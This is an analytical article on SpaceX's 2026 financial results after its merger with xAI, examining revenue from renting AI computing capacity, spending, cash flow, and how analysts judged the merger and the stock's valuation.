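| Operating profit or loss | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
| Adjusted Ebitda | −0.6 | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Capital spending | 7.7 | 15.8 | 16.4 |
| Computing capacity at end of quarter, in gigawatts | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

SpaceX's total revenue rose from $5.58 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $14.58 billion a year later, according to Fakti.bg's *SpaceX beats expectations with $14.6 billion in revenue* (2026). AI contributed $6.75 billion (75%) of the $9.0 billion increase, Starlink about $2.1 billion, and the space business about $0.1 billion. AI now brings in just over half of SpaceX's revenue, up from 17% in 2025.

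### Where did the AI revenue come from?

SpaceX reports the segment's revenue in only two lines, advertising and everything else, so any finer breakdown is an estimate. The second line includes compute rental, subscriptions to Grok and X, data licensing and, since August, Cursor.

In the second quarter, SpaceX's new rental agreements brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.19 billion in non-advertising revenue. Subscriptions, licensing and other sources brought in the remaining $0.6 billion or so, up from at most $475 million in the first quarter. That increase was far too small to explain the jump in revenue. Advertising revenue on X fell 14% from a year earlier, to $367 million.

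SpaceX attributed $6.7 billion of the third quarter's year-over-year increase to what it now calls "SI solutions and infrastructure", according to Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3*. That is nearly all of the increase, so advertising must have been about the same as a year earlier, probably $0.4 billion to $0.5 billion.

SpaceX owned Cursor for only 48 days of the quarter. To contribute $1 billion in that time, Cursor would have needed annual revenue of $7.6 billion, so it probably contributed less. If subscriptions and licensing grew to between $0.6 billion and $0.9 billion, compute rental brought in the remaining $5 billion to $6.5 billion.

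| Source of AI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Estimate, in $ billion |
|---|---|
| Compute rental | 5 to 6.5 |
| Cursor | under 1 |
| Grok and X subscriptions, data licensing | 0.6 to 0.9 |
| Advertising on X | 0.4 to 0.5 |

The subscription figure is the least reliable. SpaceX named wider use of Grok as one cause of the growth, and if Grok's sales rose sharply over the summer, rental revenue was lower, but it can't have been much lower. Anthropic's fee alone comes to $3.75 billion a quarter at the full rate, and Sriram's Reuters report, *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026), also found that most of the segment's revenue came from renting out computing capacity.

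Sriram compared the business to a cloud provider's rather than an AI lab's. xAI had set out to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but the growth that changed Barron's mind came largely from supplying computers to such competitors. The third-quarter results are therefore weak evidence of whether Grok is a success. Damodaran's reason for not raising the valuation also holds, since most of the growth still didn't come from xAI's own products.

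### How much of the growth came from the merger?

SpaceX acquired the Colossus and Colossus II data centers through its merger with xAI, and its second-quarter rental agreements were for capacity there. On the August earnings call, Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, told investors that the company had "monetized available compute capacity", meaning that it had rented out computers it already owned or leased (SpaceX, 2026).

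SpaceX could not have done this in time without xAI. If SpaceX had started building its own data center on the day of the merger and finished in 122 days, as xAI did, the center would have opened in early June, a month after Anthropic signed.

Computing capacity gives a rough idea of how much of the third quarter's revenue came from what xAI brought to the merger. SpaceX had 1.0 gigawatt at the end of March, two months after the merger and before it had raised any money from the public. It averaged about 1.55 gigawatts during the third quarter. If every gigawatt earned the same rent, the older computers brought in about two thirds of the rental revenue, or $3 billion to $4 billion, which is around half of the AI segment's growth over the year. The older computers' share is lower if SpaceX rented out its newest computers and kept the older ones for Grok.

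SpaceX's money paid for most of the newer capacity. At the rate the segment spent, xAI's own $20 billion would have covered its capital spending only until about the middle of June. On its own, xAI might have raised more money, as it had several times before, or built more slowly.

SpaceX agreed in June to buy Cursor for $60 billion, a separate purchase that owes less to the merger, although a coding tool is more useful to a company that also has AI models and computers to run them on. SpaceX trained Grok 4.5, its July model, alongside Cursor. The $60 billion doesn't appear in capital spending, and SpaceX's cash and securities fell by only about $10 billion in the quarter, so it must have paid mostly in something other than cash, presumably its own shares. That part of the growth would then have left existing shareholders owning a smaller part of the company.

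Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) credits the rental agreements with turning the xAI acquisition into a major source of revenue. The acquisition did bring SpaceX this revenue, but the merger didn't necessarily create it. Computing power was scarce whoever owned Colossus, so an independent xAI could probably have found tenants too. The merger gave the original SpaceX shareholders a claim to about 80% of the profit from the existing data centers, all of which xAI's owners would otherwise have kept.

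### Has AI stopped losing money?

In February, Root's complaint was that SpaceX's shareholders would have to pay for xAI. Part of that cost was its operating losses, and these ended in the third quarter. The segment made an operating profit of $431 million, after losses of $1.26 billion in the second quarter and $2.47 billion in the first, and $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2025. (The Free Press Journal's *SpaceX Q3 Revenue Soars 161% To $14.58 Billion* calls the $431 million net income, but it is a profit before interest and taxes, as The Business Times correctly reports.)

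The AI segment kept about 6% of its revenue as profit, compared with the 25% that Damodaran assumed for 2036. AI brought in 52% of SpaceX's revenue but only 15% of its operating profit. Starlink earned most of the remaining operating profit, with $2.37 billion.

The segment's adjusted Ebitda was about $5 billion, or 66% of revenue, which makes the business look far more profitable. The gap between the two measures, probably mostly depreciation, grew from $2.4 billion in the second quarter to about $4.5 billion in the third.

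The first rentals were also much more profitable than the later growth. Between the first and second quarters, the segment's revenue rose by $1.74 billion and its costs by $0.53 billion, so 70 cents of each extra dollar of revenue remained after the added costs and reduced the loss. Between the second and third quarters, revenue rose by $5.0 billion and costs by $3.3 billion, so 34 cents of each extra dollar remained.

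Idle or underused computers explain much of the difference. SpaceX was already paying for them in the spring, so renting them out cost little extra. When a computer stops training Grok and starts working for Anthropic, its cost probably moves from research spending to the cost of serving customers. In a sign of this shift, the segment's research spending fell by $201 million between the first and second quarters, while the cost of serving customers rose by $650 million. By the summer, growth required new computers, and SpaceX had also taken on Cursor's staff and other costs.

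Depreciation will keep rising. SpaceX spent $40 billion on AI equipment and buildings in the first nine months of 2026. If these last five years on average, they will add about $2 billion to each quarter's costs once they are all in use, nearly five times the third quarter's profit. The new equipment will bring in rent, and profit will grow if the rent exceeds depreciation and running costs.

However, 6% probably understates how much SpaceX earns from renting. The same segment pays for Grok's development, and it spent $2.2 billion on research in the second quarter. SpaceX could cut some of that spending if it only ran the rental business. It doesn't publish a separate profit for rental, so outsiders can't tell whether that business is very profitable and subsidizing Grok, or only moderately profitable.

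For the whole company, third-quarter operating profit of $2.8 billion is a better guide than net income. SpaceX's reported net income of $4.4 billion included $1 billion of "other income" and a $390 million tax benefit, according to Freedom Bunker's *SpaceX Jumps On Blowout Quarter As AI Sends Revenue, EBITDA Soaring* (2026).

SpaceX's second-quarter net loss was $541 million. Some larger figures cover other periods, such as the $4.8 billion loss for the first half of the year, nearly all of which came in the first quarter. The October results confirm the second-quarter figure. 72news.ru's *SpaceX увеличила квартальную выручку на 161%* (2026) gives a net loss of $413 million for the first nine months, which is exactly the $4.8 billion first-half loss minus the third quarter's profit.

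### Who paid for the computers?

Root worried mainly about capital spending, which has grown more than analysts first expected. SpaceX spent $19.6 billion in the third quarter, including $16.4 billion on AI, compared with a total of $6.9 billion a year earlier. Analysts predicted the third-quarter total almost exactly, but only because they had learned from underestimating the second. They had expected about $13 billion for the second quarter, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and SpaceX spent $18.4 billion.

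The next table shows how much of the spending SpaceX could cover from its own operations. The first-quarter outflow is from StatMuse's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp Class A Common Stock*, and the third-quarter outflow is from Hargreaves Lansdown (2026), a British investment platform. The second-quarter figure is derived from SpaceX's half-year accounts.

| Whole company in 2026, in $ billion | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
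|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from operations | 1.0 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| Capital spending | 10.1 | 18.4 | 19.6 |
| Free cash flow | −9.1 | −16.0 | −10.0 |

SpaceX used up about $35 billion in cash in nine months, two and a half times as much as in all of 2025. But free cash flow improved by $6 billion in the third quarter, even though capital spending rose, because operations brought in four times as much cash as in the spring. Cash from operations exceeded adjusted Ebitda, perhaps because some customers paid in advance. The free cash outflow was still larger than the $8 billion analysts had hoped for.

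AI accounts for nearly all of the shortfall. In the first nine months, Starlink and the space business together had adjusted Ebitda of about $8.0 billion and capital spending of about $8.1 billion, so, as in 2025, they had no surplus to fund AI. The AI segment had adjusted Ebitda of $5.5 billion and capital spending of $40 billion, a gap of about $34 billion.

Public investors covered the shortfall. The IPO brought in $85.7 billion after fees, and a bond sale later in June raised another $25 billion. SpaceX used part of the bond money to repay the $20 billion bank loan that had replaced the old debts of X and xAI, which left less for the expansion.

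SpaceX had $15.9 billion in cash at the end of March and used about $16 billion over the next three months. Without the IPO, that spending would have left it with no cash around the end of June, so it would presumably have borrowed money or built less. Still, Root was right that xAI would use up the cash of a business that had been able to fund itself.

But the 639 million shares sold in the IPO diluted existing shareholders by only about 5%, and the buyers paid $135 each, well above the merger price. In August, Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) suggested watching how quickly the company would spend its $100 billion. SpaceX ended September with roughly $90 billion in cash and securities, about a tenth less than three months earlier.

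### Do the computers pay for themselves within a year?

SpaceX responds to worries about its spending by saying that AI computers earn back their cost unusually fast. On the August call, Johnsen told analysts that new spending on computing had a payback period of less than one year, and that it was almost like an ordinary cost of sales because it turned into revenue so quickly. If this is right, free cash flow is negative only because SpaceX keeps buying more computers, and the deficit is a sign of opportunity rather than weakness.

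Bavto (2026), who writes about the data center industry, noticed that Johnsen never defined the cost. It could include land, power equipment, cooling and interest, or only the chips. A company that counts only the chips will calculate a much shorter payback period for the same building. The payback period also depends on whether SpaceX compares the cost with revenue or with the cash left after paying for electricity and staff.

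SpaceX spent $36 billion on the AI segment between the start of 2025 and the end of June 2026. The segment's quarterly adjusted Ebitda rose by about $5.6 billion from the first quarter of 2026 to the third, equivalent to $22 billion a year. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the investment would pay for itself in about 20 months at that rate.

This calculation could overstate or understate the payback time. Some of the computers weren't yet in use, others were training Grok instead of earning rent, and the rental agreements were still ramping up, so the payback looks longer than it is for a rented computer. But the increase in Ebitda includes Cursor, whose purchase price isn't in the $36 billion, and SpaceX also uses leased equipment, which both make the payback look shorter. Twenty months would still be very fast for a data center. Bavto compares Johnsen's claim with the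 10 to 15 years that owners traditionally allow for earning a return.

Musk's revenue estimate is consistent with a payback of around a year if running costs are excluded. He guessed in August that a watt of Nvidia's new Rubin chips would bring in $30 to $50, presumably per year. Hargreaves Lansdown puts the cost of building a gigawatt at about $30 billion to $50 billion, which is also $30 to $50 per watt. SpaceX isn't earning that much yet. In the third quarter, its AI revenue excluding advertising was running at about $28 billion a year, or $18 per watt of capacity. That average includes older chips and the computers that Grok uses.

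A quick payback is also valuable only if the tenant pays rent at least until SpaceX recovers its investment. If a tenant leaves after six months, SpaceX has a used computer and must find another tenant.

### How does the guidance compare with the forecasts Barron's used?

In October, SpaceX projected revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, far above the $22.2 billion analysts had forecast. If SpaceX reached that level and then stopped growing, its 2027 sales would be $132 billion to $148 billion, compared with the $100 billion in the Barron's column.

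AI revenue would probably exceed its forecast by even more. Starlink and the space business had combined revenue of $7 billion in the third quarter. If that grows to $8 billion by early 2027, the guidance leaves $25 billion to $29 billion for AI, or $100 billion to $116 billion a year. The column had used an estimate of $60 billion.

The Ebitda forecast of $59 billion also looks safe. It required a margin of 59%, and SpaceX's was 60% in the third quarter. Hargreaves Lansdown reports that the company expects its gross margin to dip in the fourth quarter, but at the low end of the revenue guidance, Ebitda could fall to 45% of revenue and still reach $59 billion over a year.

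SpaceX also kept its target of $100 billion in annualized revenue, or about $8.3 billion in December. Musk had said in August that SpaceX would get there if it "basically did nothing" and would probably do better, so repeating the target fell slightly short of what he had led investors to expect. The first-quarter guidance requires average monthly revenue of $11 billion to $12.3 billion, at least a third more than the December target. SpaceX can reach that only if very large contracts start on time.

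SpaceX also raised its guidance on capital spending, though the reports of 20 October conflict. Sriram wrote that SpaceX expected spending to stay near the third-quarter level, which matches what Johnsen told analysts in August, that the next two quarters would be "very similar". On the October call, Johnsen replaced this with the current, higher guidance of $35 billion to $40 billion for the fourth quarter, as The Free Press Journal, Financial Express, Fakti.bg and Hargreaves Lansdown all report.

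SpaceX's capital spending for 2026 is now projected to be between $83 billion and $88 billion. Analysts had expected $48.7 billion before the August results, according to Fortune (2026), and about $70 billion before the October results. Their forecasts of both spending and revenue have been too low because SpaceX is building faster than they expected, and each new contract needs more computers.

Free cash flow will probably get worse again before it improves. If monthly revenue rises steadily to the December target, the fourth quarter will bring in about $21 billion. At the third quarter's ratio of operating cash to revenue, operations would then produce about $14 billion in cash, and SpaceX would use up another $21 billion to $26 billion. It has the money for that, but it plans to add 10 gigawatts in 2027, which would cost $300 billion to $500 billion at Hargreaves Lansdown's cost per gigawatt.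 The firm thinks SpaceX needs to raise more cash within six months, though on an optimistic view it could pay for itself by 2028.

The forecasts behind the Barron's column were for 2030, but SpaceX will have to spend heavily before then. Just before the October results, analysts expected it to use up almost $250 billion over three years, according to Freedom Bunker. Gerut cites a forecast of $197 billion in capital spending in 2028 alone.

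Gerut also reports that analysts expect SpaceX's debt to grow from $50.7 billion in 2025 to $350 billion in 2029. But the $50.7 billion is the company's total liabilities at the end of 2025, including bills and customers' advance payments. Debt and finance leases made up $22.9 billion of it. If the forecast also counts all liabilities, SpaceX would owe lenders less than $350 billion in 2029, but most of an increase that large would still have to be borrowing.

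Musk's longer-range predictions have moved even faster than the analysts'. In August, he said that SpaceX had brought forward its internal projection of $1 trillion in annual revenue from 2031 to 2030. In October, he wrote that reaching it in 2028 was "no longer impossible" and that he expected annualized revenue of $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Even the lower figure would require revenue to more than triple between the first quarter and the end of 2027, and the data centers that would have to generate most of that revenue don't exist yet.

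## How did other commentators read the merger?

Much of the published commentary on the merger in February was hostile. Around the June IPO, the argument shifted to the price of SpaceX's stock. After the October results, many analysts raised their estimates, and one brokerage moved its rating directly from "sell" to "buy".

The critics may not all have been proved wrong, because they were asking different questions. Some asked whether the price was fair, given what people could know in February. Others asked whether Musk and the board had a sound motive, or whether the deal would turn out well.

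Suppose a trustee uses a family's money to buy a failing restaurant from the trustee's brother, and a railroad later pays a fortune for the land. The family has profited, but the trustee may still have overpaid, and may only have wanted to help the brother. The windfall is evidence of a fair price only if people could already foresee the railroad when the trustee bought the restaurant.

### Was it a rescue?

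In early February, Marcus considered four explanations for the merger and rejected three. He didn't believe that SpaceX would be better off with xAI's models and X's posts, he couldn't see how the deal would give Musk more control over important technology, and he doubted that data centers in orbit would be very profitable within a decade. He concluded that the merger was "a kind of bailout" for a company that was burning money and had no obvious business model.

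Others agreed. Black (2026), in *Musk’s AI Startup Is a Payload SpaceX Can’t Afford*, called xAI a "financial anchor" and one of the few things that could dislodge SpaceX from its lead. The Irish Times' *SpaceX IPO faces new questions after Musk’s AI merger* (2026) suggested that minority shareholders might see the merger as a "rescue operation", and noted that xAI's takeover of X had already protected one group of Musk's investors.

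Marcus also argued that the price was wrong. By his figures, the deal valued SpaceX at 60 times its 2025 revenue and xAI at a thousand times, although SpaceX had a near-monopoly and xAI was in a crowded market with falling prices.

A price of 1,000 times revenue implies revenue of only $250 million, which leaves out most of what X earned, even though SpaceX was buying X too. In *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, Asplund estimated that xAI and X together had annualized revenue of about $3.8 billion at the end of 2025. By that estimate, SpaceX paid 66 times revenue, about the same multiple as its own valuation.

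But investors wouldn't normally pay as much for a dollar of X's advertising revenue as for a dollar of fast-growing AI revenue. Musk had priced X at $45 billion, including debt, in March 2025. Subtracting that leaves $205 billion for the rest of xAI, which had revenue of $107 million in a recent quarter, according to the Irish Times. That is still about 480 times annual revenue, so Marcus's number was too high, but xAI did look expensive next to SpaceX.

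Any revenue multiple undervalues assets that aren't earning much yet, and the most important of these were xAI's data centers. Marcus thought SpaceX could have bought Anthropic for not much more than it paid for xAI. Three months later, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's computers, which gave xAI the business model he had thought it lacked.

### What does SolarCity show?

Marcus, the Irish Times and Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026) all recalled Tesla's purchase of SolarCity in 2016. Musk chaired both companies. Tesla paid $2.6 billion for a solar installer with heavy debts, and Musk justified the deal with the distant goal of solving the problem of sustainable energy. Solar is now a minor part of Tesla's business.

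The comparison is reasonable evidence about motive, since Musk had used one of his companies to rescue another before. So far, it has been a poor guide to the result. AI brought in more than half of SpaceX's revenue within eight months of the merger.

A conflict of interest is a good reason to check the price carefully, but it doesn't show that SpaceX overpaid. Shareholders sued over Tesla's purchase of SolarCity, and in 2022 a Delaware judge found that Musk had been more involved in the process than he should have been, but that Tesla had paid a fair price.

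### Did minority shareholders have a say?

According to The Week, Nils Pratley of The Guardian thought the deal must look to SpaceX's minority shareholders like a sting, carried out "with minimal scrutiny of valuation". He also complained that nobody had made a meaningful attempt to seek their views.

Musk had a majority of SpaceX's votes, so the other shareholders couldn't have voted the deal down. With no independent check on the price, they could only hope that he had valued the two companies even-handedly.

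The Nation (2026) objected to the dilution of existing owners and to the valuations, since SpaceX's had risen by $200 billion in under two months. That increase weakens the complaint, because it meant SpaceX had to hand over fewer shares for xAI. Still, no public market had tested SpaceX's valuation, so it offered minority shareholders little protection.

One could reply to Pratley that anyone who invests in a private company controlled by Musk accepts that he will make the decisions. That explains why the shareholders had so little power, but it doesn't show that Musk used his power fairly, and good quarterly results can't show that either.

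### Did rockets and AI belong together?

Musk argued that computing in space is the only way for AI to keep growing (Condon and O'Brien, 2026, *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*). The Economist's *What is Elon Musk up to?* noted that some people found this plausible, partly because data centers in orbit avoid the slow planning process on land.

The Economist found the commercial reasons for the merger "shaky". Nobody knew whether chips in space would survive repeated exposure to cosmic rays. Launches were still expensive, and Starship, which was supposed to make them cheap, was behind schedule and hadn't reached orbit. Meanwhile, xAI urgently needed more computing power. The magazine thought it more likely that Musk wanted SpaceX's profits, and perhaps some of the money from its IPO, to support xAI.

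The point about timing has held up best. Starship made its first orbital test flight only in September, and an engine problem ended it hours early, according to Sriram. Asianet Newsable reported in October that SpaceX aims to launch a demonstration of its orbital AI system in the second quarter of 2027, and that Wells Fargo expects large-scale deployment only once Starship flies more often. The rental income that made the merger look good came from data centers on the ground, so it is not evidence for the reason Musk gave for the merger in February.

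Ali Javaheri, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, made a broader argument for combining the companies, telling Axios that launches, satellite internet, defense work and AI would reinforce one another. In his view, investors could now value SpaceX as critical infrastructure and a platform rather than as a rocket company.

Marcus answered that a joint venture might have been enough. SpaceX has since launched Google's AI chips into orbit without merging with Google, so it can work on orbital computing with a separate company. But in a joint venture, SpaceX and xAI would have had to agree on who paid for the rockets and who kept the profits, with Musk again on both sides. A merger avoids renegotiating those terms for every project. It also gives the AI business much easier access to SpaceX's money, which is an advantage or a problem depending on which company a shareholder started with.

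The Economist raised another risk that got less attention. European and British regulators were investigating X, and could fine it up to 6% and 10% of global revenue respectively. It wasn't clear whether SpaceX's revenue would count after the merger. On the 2025 accounts, the maximum fines would be about $190 million and $320 million if regulators counted only the AI segment, and $1.1 billion and $1.9 billion if they counted the whole company. SpaceX could afford the fines in either case, but its shareholders had taken on a legal risk unrelated to its rocket business.

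### Why did Morningstar value SpaceX so low?

Morningstar was the most prominent doubter of the IPO price. Its report *When Unicorns Fly* (Owens and Sharma, 2026) valued SpaceX at $780 billion, about 55% below the $1.75 trillion the company sought (Fortune, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that Morningstar saw the AI division as a possible source of "value destruction".

Six days later, *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explained the reasoning in more detail. It valued rockets and Starlink at about $40 a share and considered three scenarios for AI.

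| Scenario | Probability | Value of the AI business | Value of a SpaceX share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbital data centers fail and SpaceX gives up on them around 2028 | 43% | −$82 billion | $41 |
| They work, and SpaceX supplies about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity | 50% | $284 billion | $70 |
| They beat data centers on the ground, and SpaceX supplies 20% of capacity by 2040 | 7% | $1,370 billion | $154 |
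| Weighted average | | $203 billion | $63 |

To justify the IPO price, an investor had to give the best scenario a 77% chance and rule out the worst one entirely. This calculation depends on the value Morningstar gave each scenario, but not on the probabilities it assigned them.

Those values now look too low in one respect. All three scenarios were mainly about orbit, but the unexpected revenue came from AI business on the ground. Owens and colleagues forecast AI revenue of $15.7 billion for 2026 in every scenario. The segment took in $10.9 billion in the first nine months, so it will reach $18.5 billion for the year if the fourth quarter only matches the third. They forecast between $22.6 billion and $24.2 billion for all of 2027, but SpaceX's guidance implies at least $25 billion in the first quarter alone.

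Even so, by these figures AI is worth $16.50 a share, or 41% of the value of rockets and Starlink. The original shareholders break even at 25%, so Morningstar's doubts about the stock don't support the view that SpaceX overpaid for xAI.

### Did the other doubters overlook the data centers?

Keith Snyder, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, came closer to doubting xAI itself. *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported his estimate that xAI accounted for 71% of SpaceX's $2 trillion market value in mid-June. Even assuming "almost comical growth for AI", he couldn't get his own valuation that high.

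The evidence on Grok supported Snyder. Only 1.9 million of its 117 million users, or 1.6%, paid for it, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT users in 2025. Among businesses, 3% used xAI, compared with 40% each for Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Ramp, which tracks AI adoption. SpaceX had told investors that its markets could be worth $28.5 trillion a year, nearly all of it in AI, and Snyder had no idea how the company had arrived at that number.

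Snyder did notice the rental business, and worried that xAI would end up as a "glorified Amazon Web Services", renting spare computers to Google and Anthropic because its own model couldn't compete. The description was accurate, but it was less convincing as a criticism because Amazon Web Services is very profitable. However, Amazon's cloud business has many customers, while SpaceX was relying on a handful.

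Douglas McIntyre, the editor of the financial site 24/7 Wall St., was harsher. In May, he warned in *Grok Could Undermine SpaceX IPO* (2026) that xAI's losses and Grok's poor reception in the US government could hurt the offering. In late August, he called Musk's AI dream "almost certainly a failure" in *Musk Loses The AI Race* (2026). ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were among the 25 most downloaded apps in Apple's store, but Grok wasn't. Musk had admitted that Grok was behind, yet SpaceX had put $15.8 billion into AI in a single quarter.

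McIntyre was right about Grok's position, but his conclusion about SpaceX doesn't follow, because the August article leaves out the rental income, which SpaceX had reported almost four weeks earlier. The $15.8 billion is easier to defend when other companies are paying to use the computers, though it looks reckless as a bet on a struggling chatbot.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, had seen this in May. In *xAI*, he called the Anthropic agreement "shocking but not surprising" and thought Musk should concentrate on serving other companies. He didn't think this justified the IPO price and could find no adequate financial model for it, but he thought data centers in space were plausible and "that might be enough". Among the commentators of that spring, he came closest to describing the business that SpaceX reported in October.

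### What did the supporters see?

Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley argued that most investors, as specialists in telecommunications, aerospace or AI, understood only part of SpaceX and missed how the parts connected. He thought valuing the company was "more of an ‘and’ problem than an ‘or’ problem". None of the 40 clients he had asked owned the stock. Asianet Newsable reported these remarks in early October, when Morgan Stanley's target for the stock was $300.

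The rocket business and Starlink already had a well-established connection before the merger, because SpaceX launches its own satellites at cost while competitors have to pay another company for launches. xAI's main link to SpaceX so far has been financial. Jonas also suggested that the complexity that makes SpaceX hard to value is what gives the stock its value. Complexity can hide bad news as easily as good, and while it may explain why investors have missed something, it doesn't produce cash.

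The investment firm ARK was more specific about how rockets and AI might fit together. Its analysts Tasha Keeney and Daniel Maguire estimated that a fully reusable Starship could eventually cut launch costs to $100 per kilogram or less, which would make orbital data centers economical. This is the best version of Musk's February argument because observers can check, in turn, whether SpaceX recovers the upper stage, how soon it flies again, and what a launch then costs. Wells Fargo, which also recommended the stock, didn't expect SpaceX to catch the upper stage until late 2027 or early 2028.

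The October results also supported ARK's Brett Winton, who had expected in February that computing power would stay scarce. Prices and capacity were ahead of ARK's forecasts. ARK had expected SpaceX to have less than 8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, while Musk was now planning 13, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, NVDA Jump Overnight*. But Winton pointed out that SpaceX might depend on too few customers.

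Winton publicly predicted the shortage in February, before anyone knew the results, so the rise in xAI's value wasn't pure luck. But one optimistic firm's forecast doesn't show that a neutral buyer would have paid $250 billion for xAI at the time.

### Who changed their mind after the October results?

The biggest reversal came from Glenn Thum, an analyst at the brokerage PhillipCapital. On 23 October he upgraded SpaceX from "sell" to "buy" and raised his price target from $75 to $250, as Asianet Newsable's *This SpaceX Bear Flips To Being A Bull* reported. He cited higher rental prices, the company's move into profit, and $608 million of revenue from Cursor. He also warned that power and cooling shortages could slow data center construction, and that 2027 revenue might fall short of four times the first-quarter guidance.

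Most other firms raised their estimates too. The table gives a selection from two Asianet Newsable articles, *SpaceX’s Q3 Beat Has Analysts Looking Beyond Starlink To AI And Starship* and *SPCX Stock Eyes Best Week In Nearly 3 Months*, plus PhillipCapital. Morningstar's figure is its estimate of what the stock is worth, while the others are targets for its future price.

| Firm | Before the results | After the results |
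|---|---|---|
| Morningstar | $62 | $70 |
| Susquehanna | $173 | $176 |
| Citi | $200 | $240 |
| PhillipCapital | $75 | $250 |
| Morgan Stanley | $300 | $300 |
| Cantor Fitzgerald | $246 | $345 |
| JPMorgan | $240 | $500 |

The highest figure is seven times the lowest, although everyone had seen the same accounts. Investors were also undecided. The stock rose almost 8% the day after the results, to $159.31, then closed the next day at $147.06, slightly below its price before the rise.

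Hargreaves Lansdown changed its mind more gradually. In July, in *SpaceX (Coverage Initiation)*, it thought the valuation left no room for delays or setbacks. In August, in *SpaceX (Q2 Results)*, it found the valuation "less of a stretch", partly because the stock had fallen. By October it was "cautiously optimistic". It found the strategy of renting out computers very attractive and thought revenue forecasts needed to at least double.

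The firm became more positive even though SpaceX was spending its cash faster. In July it calculated that the IPO proceeds would last about nine quarters, but in October it expected SpaceX to need more cash within six months. Its optimism makes sense if the spending earns a good return, but also depends on investors continuing to provide money.

### Why did Morningstar hardly move?

Morningstar's estimate rose by only $8, but the firm raised its valuation of AI by roughly 70% while becoming less optimistic about the older businesses. After the October results, it valued rockets and Starlink at $35 a share and cash at $7, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Jumps 10% Premarket*. That leaves about $28 for AI, up from $16.50 in June.

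In October, Morningstar still doubted that high revenue would lead to high returns. It recognized that SpaceX could provide computing power cheaply, but saw no advantage that competitors would struggle to copy. Its *SpaceX earnings*, published after the August results, had called the growth in rental revenue "eye-watering but not surprising" and concluded that the cost of the AI investments outweighed the rent.

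Morningstar puts SpaceX's cost of capital, the annual return its investors require, at 9.3%. If SpaceX spends $100 on a data center that earns 9.3% a year indefinitely, the data center is worth $100, and shareholders are no better off however many SpaceX builds. If the data center earned 25% a year, roughly what Morningstar estimates for rockets and Starlink, it would be worth about $270. So if competition eventually pushes returns down to the cost of capital, revenue can double with almost no effect on the value of the stock. If SpaceX does recover its costs within a year and can keep renting out the same computers, Morningstar is far too pessimistic.

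### Is AI now supporting the rockets?

Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum Group, argued the opposite of the February criticism, telling Sriram that the AI business was providing "operating strength and leverage" that would carry over into satellites and launches. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management similarly thought investors undervalued a business that was helping to finance the rest of SpaceX.

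This may become true, but it wasn't in the third quarter, when AI was still using far more money than it brought in. Newman has a better case if the point is that AI helps SpaceX raise money, since many investors in October were valuing the company largely for its AI revenue.

Of the February critics, Root made the clearest public reversal. Marcus doesn't appear to have commented on the merger since the results came in. Root, Thum and Hargreaves Lansdown all became more positive because of AI revenue. That revenue is evidence about how the merger turned out, and much less about how Musk and the board agreed the price. Hargreaves Lansdown still called governance "probably SpaceX's biggest risk factor" in October, as it had in July, because Musk controls about 85% of the votes.

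That risk may soon matter again. Newman thought SpaceX's growing strength made a merger with Tesla feel imminent, and Barclays had suggested that SpaceX would be the more likely buyer, although neither company had committed to a deal. Both companies are now public, and The D&O Diary argued in March that a merger between public companies under Musk would probably bring legal challenges over valuation, process and disclosure.

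## Can SpaceX count on the money it earns from renting out computers?

When Damodaran declined to raise his forecast in September, he told Barron's that the rental deals weaken the case for SpaceX as an AI company. He compared the company to a young manufacturer that builds a large factory for a business it expects to grow enormously, then leases three quarters of the space to its biggest competitors.

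A manufacturer with no successful product can rent factory space to its competitors, but it earns good rent only while they are short of space. Once they have enough factories of their own, the rent falls, and the manufacturer still has no successful product. Damodaran thinks the same could happen to SpaceX unless it develops its own AI applications.

The analogy fits SpaceX fairly well. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month* noted in June that xAI built the Colossus data centers to train Grok and ended up with more computers than it needed. SpaceX also sees its largest AI market in products. Of the $28.5 trillion in potential markets it described to investors, $22.7 trillion was AI applications for businesses and only $2.4 trillion was AI infrastructure.

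But Damodaran's forecast of AI revenue consisted mainly of product sales. If Grok's prospects haven't changed, the rent is extra revenue, and SpaceX should be worth more than he estimated. The objection is therefore strong only if the rent won't last or if renting out computers holds back SpaceX's own products.

### Who rents the computers, and on what terms?

Anthropic is the largest customer. In May it agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 Nvidia chips at Colossus and Colossus II, and the companies have enlarged the deal several times since. Anthropic disclosed the new terms in its IPO prospectus in October. It expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, probably in December, and at most $120.5 billion through 2029, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026).

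Google signed a deal in June to rent about 110,000 chips. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) gives the fee as $920 million a month from October 2026. The third known customer is Reflection AI, a startup that plans to release open-source models. It pays $150 million a month, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026).

| Customer | Monthly fee at the full rate | Contract runs until | Maximum total | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
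|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $3.1 billion | 2029 | $120.5 billion | after January 2027 for some agreements, after March 2027 for others |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | about $30 billion | after 31 December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | $150 million | end of 2029 | about $6 billion | after the first three months, which are over |

The exit terms for Google come from PYMNTS, a payments news site, and those for Reflection from Quartz (2026).

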